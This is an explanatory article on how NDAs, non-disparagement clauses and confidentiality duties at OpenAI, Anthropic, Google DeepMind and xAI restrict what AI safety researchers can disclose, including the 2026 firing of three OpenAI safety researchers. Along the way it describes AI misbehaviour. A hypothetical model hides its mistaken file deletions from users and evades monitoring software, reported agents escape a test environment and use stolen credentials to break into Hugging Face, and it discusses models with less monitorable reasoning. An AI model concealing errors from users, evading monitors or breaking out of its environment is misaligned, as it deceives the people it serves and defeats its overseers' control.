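# How NDAs and Confidentiality Shape What AI Alignment Researchers Can Publish or Warn About

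## How a safety finding reaches the public, and the agreements in its way

AI alignment researchers study whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend, and how to make it do so. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, because only they have the newest models. Before a model's release, company staff and a few outside groups given access test it for dangerous or deceptive behaviour. The results matter to users, lawmakers and other researchers, but whether the testers may share them depends largely on contracts they signed before they had any findings.

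### What the agreements forbid

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information. A researcher who tells a friend how a secret model did on a test has broken the agreement, whether the result was good or bad. In employment contracts, the same promise usually appears as a confidentiality duty.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the other party, even when the criticism is true and based on public information. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who reported on OpenAI's exit contracts in 2024, said in a remark quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog that a former employee might break such a clause by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality.

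The *Speak Out Act* (2022) of the U.S. Congress has statutory definitions of both clauses, and they differ in the same way. The first bars a party from disclosing or discussing certain conduct or information, the second from making "a negative statement about another party". (The act limits such clauses only in disputes over sexual assault and harassment, so it does nothing for a researcher with a safety finding.) A few sentences that an employee might say show how the two come apart:

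| Statement | Breaks a confidentiality duty? | Breaks a non-disparagement clause? |
|---|---|---|
| "The unreleased model did very well on our security tests." | Yes | No |
| "The safety document they published last week is careless." | No | Yes |
| "The unreleased model hides its mistakes from users." | Yes | Probably |

Only some of the information a company wants to keep quiet qualifies as a trade secret. In federal law, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret cases requires that the owner have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A contract can cover much more than trade secrets, and the contracts in use at AI companies do.

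### One finding, four routes

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gives an unreleased model 200 office tasks on a computer. In 12 of them, the model deletes a file by mistake, replaces it with an older copy and tells the user that everything went as planned. Besides this result, the researcher's notes include a guess about which training step produced the behavior, the prompts that trigger it most reliably, a trick the model used to evade the company's monitoring software, two similar cases from customers with early access, and the planned release date.

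The company can report the result in a research paper or in the system card, the safety document that developers issue with a new model. The researcher cannot release either one on their own. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, every xAI employee must sign an agreement not to disclose or publish confidential information unless their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. Companies give or refuse that kind of permission through pre-publication review, in which someone checks a paper, post or talk before it appears and can delay, change or stop it. A researcher who publishes without permission has broken the employment agreement and can lose their job.

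The law now requires some publication. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. But companies still write the documents, and incident reports go to a state office rather than to the public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that companies alone still decide which safety incidents become public.

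A company that wants to publish a safety finding may also have promised another party not to. Martinez (2025) points out that a developer's disclosures under SB 53 may involve information that its existing NDAs protect. NDAs usually make an exception for disclosures the law requires, but some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary, and the exception probably does not cover those. If data bought from a supplier explained the 12 concealed deletions, the supplier's contract could prevent the company from including that explanation in the system card.

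If the company leaves the result out and the researcher, still employed there, wants to tell a journalist, the agreement signed at the start of the job applies. Xuechen Li, the engineer whom xAI sued, signed his on 26 February 2024, the day he began work. It applies "during and after" employment, and it defines confidential information to include trade secrets and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Under wording like this, the concealment result would be confidential even if a court would not call it a trade secret, because a rival's sales staff could quote it to customers.

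The most immediate consequence of breaking the agreement is dismissal. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

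A lawsuit can follow. If the information is a trade secret, a court can use the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* to order the person to stop and to compensate the owner for its losses. If the breach was wilful and malicious, the court can also award up to twice that sum in additional damages, plus legal fees. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, with a sentence of up to ten years in prison. But the crime requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which fits an engineer who takes code to a rival much better than a researcher who gives a warning.

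The employee does have one lawful way to take a finding outside the company, which is a protected disclosure. This is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation, if the report meets set conditions on its content and recipient. A related federal rule removes trade secret liability for a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. On paper, OpenAI goes further by allowing its staff to take concerns to any outside authority, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first.

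These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists. In the European Union, the same policy notes, the law may protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The federal rule also requires that a report concern lawbreaking, which fits AI badly because a model that hides its mistakes may break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that whistleblower law protected people who reported violations, while the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

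The confidentiality duty continues after an employee resigns, and xAI can require a departing employee to sign a termination certificate. In it, the employee confirms that they have kept to the agreement and have searched for and returned all company documents. Anyone who handled confidential information on a personal computer must also let xAI check that the copies are gone. Even facts that an employee has only memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the definition, according to *Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

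Li's case shows what can follow an alleged breach. xAI says that he copied confidential files in July 2025, on the day he completed the sale of about $7 million of company stock, and then resigned to join OpenAI. It sued him on 28 August. Five days later Judge Rita Lin ordered him to hand over his personal electronic devices, Courthouse News reported. The dispute was about product technology, not a warning, and Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Still, a former researcher considering speaking about the 12 deletions has to consider the risk of facing lawyers and a laptop search well before any verdict.

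A company may also ask a departing employee to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the employer, often in return for money or equity. The release may include a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI used such clauses until 2024, when it told staff it would drop them, Quartz reported. These clauses bar criticism that the confidentiality duty allows. For example, once a company publishes a system card, its contents are no longer secret, so a former employee may say the card is misleading unless they have signed a non-disparagement clause.

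A person can be liable for disparagement even if what they said was true. Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, describes a case in which a court held that true statements about an insurance fraud investigation were disparaging and made the speaker liable. The firm adds that an employer may find it hard to prove how much money a remark cost it, and that a contract can avoid this problem by setting the damages in advance.

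An outside evaluator might discover the same behaviour without any help from the researcher, but only after signing an access agreement. This is the contract that sets what an evaluator may see of a model or company, and what it may publish afterwards. The evaluator signs before the testing starts, when neither side knows what the tests will turn up. The company may reserve a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from the evaluator's report, or a veto over the whole report. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published a report with redactions.)

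Contracts between organisations tend to define confidential information loosely. Anthropic's contract for customers (not evaluators) covers whatever a party identifies as confidential and whatever the other party should reasonably understand to be confidential. Under a clause like that, test results from an unreleased model would be confidential even if nobody marked them as such. An evaluator that publishes them faces a claim for breach of contract. It may also face a trade secret claim, because the U.S. Code's definition of misappropriation includes disclosure by someone who acquired a secret under a duty to keep it. The more likely penalty is losing access to the company's next model, which the company has no obligation to let the evaluator test.

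### The reasons for secrecy, and how much of the finding each one covers

Companies have good reasons to restrict what researchers say, and the main one is to protect trade secrets. xAI counts model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts and general know-how among its secrets, and notes that an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A competitor that learns the method saves much of that money, and no court can make the method secret again. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that let each employee decide what to publish could lose that protection.

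This reason clearly applies to the guess about the training step in the invented case. It applies much less well to the result alone, though a company could argue that the result would show rivals which mistakes to avoid. Some companies have taken the argument much further. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

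Security is a reason for confidentiality separate from competition. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's servers and has no duty to keep its safeguards on. A thief or a foreign government would benefit from knowing where the weights are, who can reach them and what the monitoring software misses. Publishing these details for well-meaning readers would reveal them to attackers too. OpenAI cites the national security implications of its technology when it explains why current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets. Security justifies an absolute restriction that may last for years, but only on a small range of subjects, which does not include the concealment rate.

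An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. The prompts that bring out the concealment and the trick that defeated the monitor are both examples, since either could help someone who wants a model to misbehave unseen. Sometimes even revealing that a flaw exists is hazardous for a while, because attackers then know where to look. The case for withholding such information is strong until the company has fixed the flaw, and weaker afterwards. Once the instructions for reproducing the flaw are removed, the hazard seldom requires withholding the conclusion.

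The two customers also have a claim to privacy, because they let a model work on their files but did not agree to appear in a safety report. That claim justifies removing names, documents and anything else that would identify them, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of cases.

Unlike the other grounds for confidentiality, securities law has little to do with the subject of the information. If a company's shares trade publicly, news of a serious flaw in its main product may move the price, and an employee who mentions the flaw to one investor gives that investor an unfair advantage. Companies preparing to sell shares must also be careful about what they announce. Anthropic (2026) used a short notice under Rule 135, which limits what such a notice may contain, to disclose in June that it had submitted a draft registration for a public offering. AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee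 stock sale plans post IPO* (2026), relaying The Information, reports that the company considered making rank-and-file staff sell their stock only through preset trading plans, to meet concerns about insider trading. A company can cite securities law to restrict almost any important fact, including the release date and the concealment result, but only until it has told everyone at once, so the concern about unequal knowledge is also a reason to publish widely.

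Suppose an editor removes the training step, the prompts, the monitoring trick, the customers' details and the release date from the researcher's notes. The remaining finding is that the model hid a mistake from its user in 12 of 200 tasks. Apart from a delay for repairs or for the stock market, none of the five reasons for secrecy gives much ground for withholding that finding, but every agreement along the four routes is broad enough to block it. A good reason for secrecy is therefore not enough to justify an agreement. Each restriction must also withhold only what its stated reason covers.

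## Non-disparagement clauses in employment and exit contracts

Non-disparagement clauses are meant to protect a company's reputation. They cover even opinions about published documents, so trade secrecy, security and the other grounds for confidentiality do little to justify them. OpenAI included such a clause in its exit papers until May 2024. Anthropic had them in severance agreements and some employment contracts until about the same time, and some of Google DeepMind's British staff still have one in their contracts.

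### OpenAI's exit papers

When senior people left OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders could only guess at the reasons because no former employee would talk. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff, which explained their silence. A few days later, she described the related documents in a second story.

Much of the pay at OpenAI came as equity, in units that vested over time, becoming the employee's property after a set period of work. According to Piper, departing employees received a letter saying that anyone with vested units had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days to keep them. The release also contained a promise not to disparage the company, so a document that most people would expect to deal with lawsuits also limited what former employees could say in public.

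According to the passage of Piper's first story that the software developer Willison (2024) reprinted on his blog, an employee could lose all their vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement, or by signing and later breaking it. Piper put the equity's likely value at millions of dollars. The ban on criticism, and with it the risk of losing the equity, lasted for the rest of the employee's life.

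The agreement also barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed, so they could not tell a journalist who asked about their silence that they had signed it.

Some people had much less than 60 days. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a commentary with long extracts from both Vox stories, quotes Piper's finding that the papers expired after seven days in two cases. A week is little time to find an outside lawyer, let alone get advice on an unusual contract. Piper wrote that most former employees gave in. After one declined the first version and took legal advice, the company changed its threat from canceling his equity to preventing him from selling it.

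That second threat was nearly as serious. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange, and holders could cash them in mainly at sales the company organised. Someone shut out of those sales would still own the units but might be unable to cash them in for many years. A company could shut every critic out of its sales and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and forecasting researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He expected to lose his equity, which The New York Times later put at about $1.7 million and which he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly that he had given up the money to stay free to criticise, and his remarks helped to expose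 the arrangement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the first story within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper's second story made that harder to accept. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's employee equity gave OpenAI wide power to take back units or block their sale, and they carried Altman's signature, dated April 2023. Other senior executives had signed the exit papers. The documents show that the power to cancel equity was part of the company's formal structure and that Altman had personally approved it. He may not have read every provision, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare.

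In a memo that CNBC saw, OpenAI then told each former employee that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. Under those terms, Kokotajlo also kept his equity. OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. It did not say how many people had these mutual clauses.

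### What a small risk costs

Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because the company would also have had no reason to take it if the threat of losing equity had silenced everybody.

Suppose a former employee with $2 million in vested equity wants to post a criticism of a safety document that the company has published. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would act against her, her expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. Nobody will pay her for the post. If it leads the company to test its models better, the benefit is spread across everyone the models affect, and her own share is tiny. She will post only if she is willing to spend the equivalent of $100,000 on a public good.

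Even that figure is too low for someone in Kokotajlo's position, because losing $2 million hurts far more when it is 85% of what a person owns. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each halving of wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a person with about $2.35 million would pay roughly $213,000 to eliminate a 5% chance of losing $2 million, more than double the expected loss of $100,000.

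The short deadlines matter for the same reason. The 5% is her own guess, made without knowing what a court would allow. If a lawyer persuaded her that the true chance was 0.5%, her expected loss would fall to $10,000, and she might well speak. But an employee with a week to decide is unlikely to get that advice before signing, and afterwards the secrecy term makes it awkward even to ask former colleagues how they read the agreement.

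A former employee risks the same $2 million whether they call a research paper sloppy or warn of a disaster. They might accept that risk once, for something grave, but they have much less reason to accept it for the ordinary criticism through which outsiders usually learn how well a laboratory works.

The 5% chance assumed in this calculation may be too high. The events of May 2024 suggest that seizing a safety critic's savings would have been a public relations disaster for OpenAI. An employee who saw that might have put the chance at one in a thousand, which would make the expected loss $2,000. Nobody surveyed the people who signed, so their actual estimates are unknown. But Piper's report that most gave in suggests that few regarded the threat as empty, at least when they had to choose between signing and the money.

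Signing is also easier than staying silent later. A person who leaves on good terms and has no complaint sees almost nothing to lose in promising never to criticise the company. The promise becomes a burden years later, perhaps when the company publishes a plan that the former employee thinks is reckless but has signed away the right to criticise.

### How a secret clause misleads the audience

People outside a company draw conclusions from what former staff do not say. If a dozen safety researchers leave and none of them complains, it is reasonable to think that nothing was badly wrong. A secret non-disparagement clause makes this inference unreliable, but outsiders have no reason to doubt it because they don't know the clause exists.

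In a hypothetical example, a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has a serious safety problem. Former staff can speak freely, and the chance that they all keep quiet is 20% if there is a problem and 90% if there isn't. If they all keep quiet, the reader should lower the probability of a problem to about 18%.

Now suppose that all of them have signed a non-disparagement clause that makes the probability of silence 95% if there is a problem and 99% if there isn't. Their silence now carries almost no information, so a reader who knows about the clause will correctly put the probability of a problem at about 49%. A reader who doesn't know about it will still say 18% and be reassured without good reason.

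So publishing the clause would correct the reader's mistake, but it would not supply the missing criticism. The reader would know only that they could conclude nothing from the absence of criticism. Even that would considerably help a regulator deciding whether to look more closely or an engineer considering a job offer.

A non-disparagement clause stops former employees from criticizing the company but leaves them free to say how careful it is. This misleads outsiders more than silence alone would, because someone who collects public comments from former staff will find only praise and may take it for the general view.

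### Anthropic's severance agreements

OpenAI's reversal led people to ask whether its competitors used similar agreements. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident Anthropic had, citing private information he could not share. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to disparage it or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

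The replies showed how hard such a claim is to check. Current Anthropic employees wrote that they were under no such agreement, and one had reread his contract to be sure. But OpenAI's staff could have said the same before May 2024, since they saw the clause only when they left. A person who had left Anthropic in June 2023 also denied having signed one. Another participant pointed out that Kokotajlo could truthfully say that too, because he had refused to sign. The former employee then added that Anthropic had never offered him one, which ruled out the practice only in his case. Habryka would not say how many cases he knew of, or whether his source was breaking a contract by talking to him.

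Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a reply on the forum that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was now free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns.

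Severance pay is new money, so a departing employee who turns it down is no poorer than before, whereas OpenAI's employees stood to lose equity that was pay for work they had already done. Someone who refuses a hypothetical $50,000 in severance gives up that amount to stay free to speak, while refusing OpenAI's terms might have cost forty times as much.

The two cases are more alike in their secrecy. If a former Anthropic employee believed they could not mention the agreement, outsiders would misread their silence just as they misread the silence at OpenAI. How often this happened depends on how many people signed, and neither Habryka nor McCandlish gave a number. McCandlish's assurance was narrower than a full release, since it covered only safety concerns and he did not say who would decide what counts as one.

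### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

Two years later a similar dispute broke out in London over a clause staff had accepted when they were hired. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's military work for Israel and the United States. She had stopped working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April, using up sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall.

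Liguori could have broken her contract by saying that she was disgusted with Google, even if she had kept every secret she knew. Much of what she criticised was already public, and she worked in a different part of the company from the military contracts. She was not reporting the result of a safety test.

She told the BBC that, in principle, her contract barred her from criticising Google for her entire life, and that she had decided to disregard it. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some referred to George Orwell's *1984*.

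The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that many staff had to sign the clause to get the job. One employee told the Post that the public deserved to know about possible harms from AI and often learned of them only when staff spoke out. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* called the clause an NDA, although removing it would leave the staff's confidentiality duties in place.

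Google made two concessions. An executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) confirms that existing contracts are unchanged. Google added that it has internal channels for safety concerns and has always encouraged open dialogue about them.

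The employees want Google to amend the old contracts as well, and they have a good argument. An executive's assurance describes how the company behaves now, so a researcher thinking of leaving in 2030 would have to trust later executives to do the same. Accounts of the assurance also differ. Radar Digital reports Google as saying that it does not apply the ban to former staff, while The A.V. Club reports it as saying only that it does not plan to enforce the ban. If Google does not intend to use the clause against former staff, it gives up nothing by releasing them in writing, as OpenAI did in 2024. Keeping the clause makes sense only if the company wants to be able to use it or wants people to be cautious because it exists.

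The risk of extreme cases, such as a competitor paying a former manager to attack Google, hardly justifies keeping a lifelong ban on criticism in the contract of every engineer who signed the old form. Google might reply that it wants the option only for such cases, but it could write a clause about paid attacks instead. One of the employees who spoke to the Post drew the harsher conclusion that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Whether courts would enforce such clauses and whether unenforceable ones still silence people are separate questions with their own evidence.

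Neither concession lets current employees criticise Google in public. The new contracts drop only the ban that continued after employment, and the executive's assurance covers only people who have left. A DeepMind researcher who wants to speak critically must still resign first, and one on an old contract must then rely on the assurance. Google has not disclosed how many people have old contracts.

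The dispute was still open on 9 November, when Ette Media published an interview with Liguori in *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026). She said the legal risk had been worth taking and urged others to take it. She distinguished between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She thinks her colleagues overestimate the 5% in the earlier calculation. Google's assurance suggests she may be right about former staff, but she had no such assurance when she decided to speak.

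### The three cases compared

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind in Britain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving, in a general release | On leaving, in severance agreements; at hiring in some contracts outside the US | At hiring |
| Sanction | Loss of vested equity, or exclusion from sales of it | Possible claim for breach of contract; no tie to vested equity | Possible claim for breach of contract; no reported tie to equity |
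| Duration | Life | Unlimited, by Habryka's account | Life under old contracts; until departure under new ones |
| Secrecy | Signers could not acknowledge the agreement | Some agreements unclear; Habryka said that signers had promised secrecy | No reported ban on mentioning the clause |
| Remedy | Clause dropped; written release for former staff, except from mutual clauses | Clause dropped from standard agreements; no enforcement against safety concerns; signers may say that they signed | Contracts changed for new hires; assurance for former staff; old contracts unchanged |

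OpenAI's clause was the harshest on nearly every point, and it also got the most complete remedy. Google's puts less money at risk but reaches people earlier, when they apply for a job. Neither applying nor leaving is a good time to agree never to criticize a company. Applicants can bargain because they can still take another job, but they don't know what they may one day want to say. Departing employees know exactly what they are giving up, but at OpenAI they had a large sum at stake.

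Google's clause misleads the public less, because staff could compare contracts and Liguori could tell the BBC what hers contained. That openness is probably why only about two weeks passed between the first reports of her resignation and the Post's story on the contracts.

### The employers' case

Companies in many industries use non-disparagement clauses, and the best argument for them concerns people who leave on bad terms. If a laboratory dismisses a researcher for poor work and the researcher publicly claims it was for raising a safety concern, the company can't easily respond without disclosing the researcher's personnel file. The company may prefer to pay the researcher not to criticize it, and the researcher may prefer the money to an argument, so there seems to be nothing sinister about such an agreement.

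A much narrower clause would be enough. It could cover only the dismissal, expire after two years and allow the researcher to say, "I accepted money in return for not discussing why I left." A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested roughly this design. At an AI company, even this clause would need an exception, because sometimes a safety warning is the reason for the dismissal, and an agreement not to discuss the dismissal would then hide the warning as well.

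A company can also point out that the public gives an insider's words extra weight, so a false accusation from a former employee does unusual damage. Defamation law already covers false statements of fact, but suing is slow and expensive, and employers understandably want something easier to use. A non-disparagement clause is easier mainly because it also covers true criticism.

Mutual clauses are easier to defend as fair because they also protect the employee, for instance from a former manager who disparages them to their next employer. This may be why OpenAI left them in place. But a mutual clause can suit both sides and still be bad for everyone else, particularly if the employee is senior and knows more than most people about the company's safety work. A clause that barred both sides only from personal attacks would protect the employee's career without covering criticism of the company's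 products or safety plans.

All three companies gave up at least part of their clauses once the public knew about them. OpenAI's chief executive said he was embarrassed, Anthropic's co-founder said the terms conflicted with its mission, and Google stopped asking new staff for the lifelong promise. A company that depended on lifelong silence to protect its business would presumably have defended it, but these companies acted under pressure, so this does not prove that the clauses were useless to them.

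The remaining defence of non-disparagement clauses is that adults may consent to sell their right to complain, and other people should be able to rely on their promises. This has some force when a clause affects only the two parties who sign it. In AI safety, however, the people who most need the criticism are users, regulators and other researchers, who have no part in the negotiation and, if the clause is secret, do not know that it took place.

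## Confidentiality duties of current staff and dismissals for breaking them

Dropping non-disparagement clauses from exit agreements does little for researchers who still work at these companies. They owe their employer a duty of confidentiality, and in the United States the company can dismiss them for breaching it without having to prove the breach. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. Two months later, outsiders still have no good way to tell whether the company was enforcing its rules or getting rid of critics.

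### How the duty works during employment

A confidentiality duty as broad as xAI's covers nearly everything a safety researcher learns at work, including which experiments failed. Nobody could recruit a colleague or chat at a conference while obeying it literally, so in practice staff follow custom, judging what they can say by what senior people say in public and what managers tolerate.

Companies also limit what employees may see of each other's work, and their systems usually log who opens which file. An employee can therefore break the rules just by reading a document meant for someone else. A company can search its own laptops, email and chat channels at any time, but it needs the owner's cooperation to search a personal phone. An employee whose job is at stake may find it hard to refuse.

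Under California's Labor Code, either side may end a job of no fixed length at will. The employer needs neither a good reason nor evidence, as long as it does not act for a reason the law forbids, such as the employee's race or a protected disclosure. So an American company doesn't strictly need a breach of confidentiality to dismiss a researcher, but a breach gives it a lawful reason to cite if the researcher later alleges retaliation. In Britain, an employee with enough service can demand written reasons and ask a tribunal whether the dismissal was fair.

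Confidentiality is more awkward for safety staff than for most employees because their job often involves talking to outsiders. For example, an evaluator investigating an accident might ask an employee why the monitoring software missed a runaway agent for six hours. An honest answer would reveal how the monitor works. If the employee's manager has told him to help the evaluator, but the security team has told everyone not to discuss the monitor, he will probably ask the manager, get an informal yes and answer, leaving no record that he had permission.

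### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In July 2026 OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation and Balesni also worked on the incident. Wang had coined "pacing" to mean slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used the word in an open letter in July.

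Balesni also worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models reason in readable text, which helps people catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs make that reasoning harder to see. In September a press article described such a design in Astra, a new OpenAI model, and the company set out to find the source. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

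In its first public statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Each of the three then described on X what the company had told them.

Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. According to the Associated Press, he pointed out that talking to METR was his job.

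Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she asked the IT department to remove that access once she no longer needed it, but IT did not act. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes".

On 8 October the fired researchers published a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC, gives the fullest account. The researchers denied leaking to The Information about less monitorable designs or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". By their account, Korbak had believed his close contact with evaluators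 was within the rules, and Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to bring in the outside auditors it had promised, keep its models monitorable and let its safety staff continue talking to outside researchers.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised their work, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." When TechCrunch asked which policies the three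 had broken, the company did not answer directly.

The phone checks and the Signal chats became public later in October. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

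### What is agreed, and what records could settle the rest

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three and dismissed them, and that at least Korbak and Balesni worked with people outside the company. Both say such work is valuable, but they disagree about whether these three did it within the rules. The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, or which written rule it thinks each broke.

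| Question | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's answer | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | No | They mishandled sensitive information; no details given | What they sent, compared with the permissions they had |
| Were the rules clear? | Policies were still being developed during the Hugging Face investigation | Yes | Dated copies of the policies, and managers' instructions to the three |
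| Did Wang misuse the executive's inbox? | No; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | No details given | Her request to IT, the email system's logs and her message to the executive |
| Did their safety work or views cause the dismissals? | Yes | No | Records of why the inquiry into each began, and OpenAI's treatment of others who did the same things |

OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. A person can mishandle information without giving it to anyone unauthorized, for instance by discussing it on a personal phone. In the statements that reporters quoted, OpenAI did not name the three researchers as the source of the Astra article. They could therefore have broken a rule even if their firmest denial, that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, is true. "Clear policies" could also mean an old general ban on disclosure that gave no useful guidance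 on an investigation like METR's.

The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they look. If, for example, 60% of safety researchers who never leak use that setting with outside colleagues and 90% of leakers do, finding it turned on should raise a 10% suspicion of a particular researcher to about 14%. If OpenAI has a written rule requiring work conversations to stay on recorded channels, using the setting was a breach whatever the messages contained. Either way, the setting may have destroyed the best evidence of what the three told Greenblatt, including evidence that could have cleared them.

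An outside lawyer acceptable to both sides could settle most of the items in the table in a few weeks. The lawyer would read everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish only conclusions about which rule existed on which date, whether a manager had given permission, and whether other employees had done the same without punishment. Publishing these conclusions wouldn't require revealing a model design. A lawsuit could also force both sides to produce their records, and a judge can seal the sensitive ones. But a lawsuit would take much longer, and if the contracts require private arbitration, the public might never see the result.

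### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Company politics may also explain the dismissals. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive a few months earlier.

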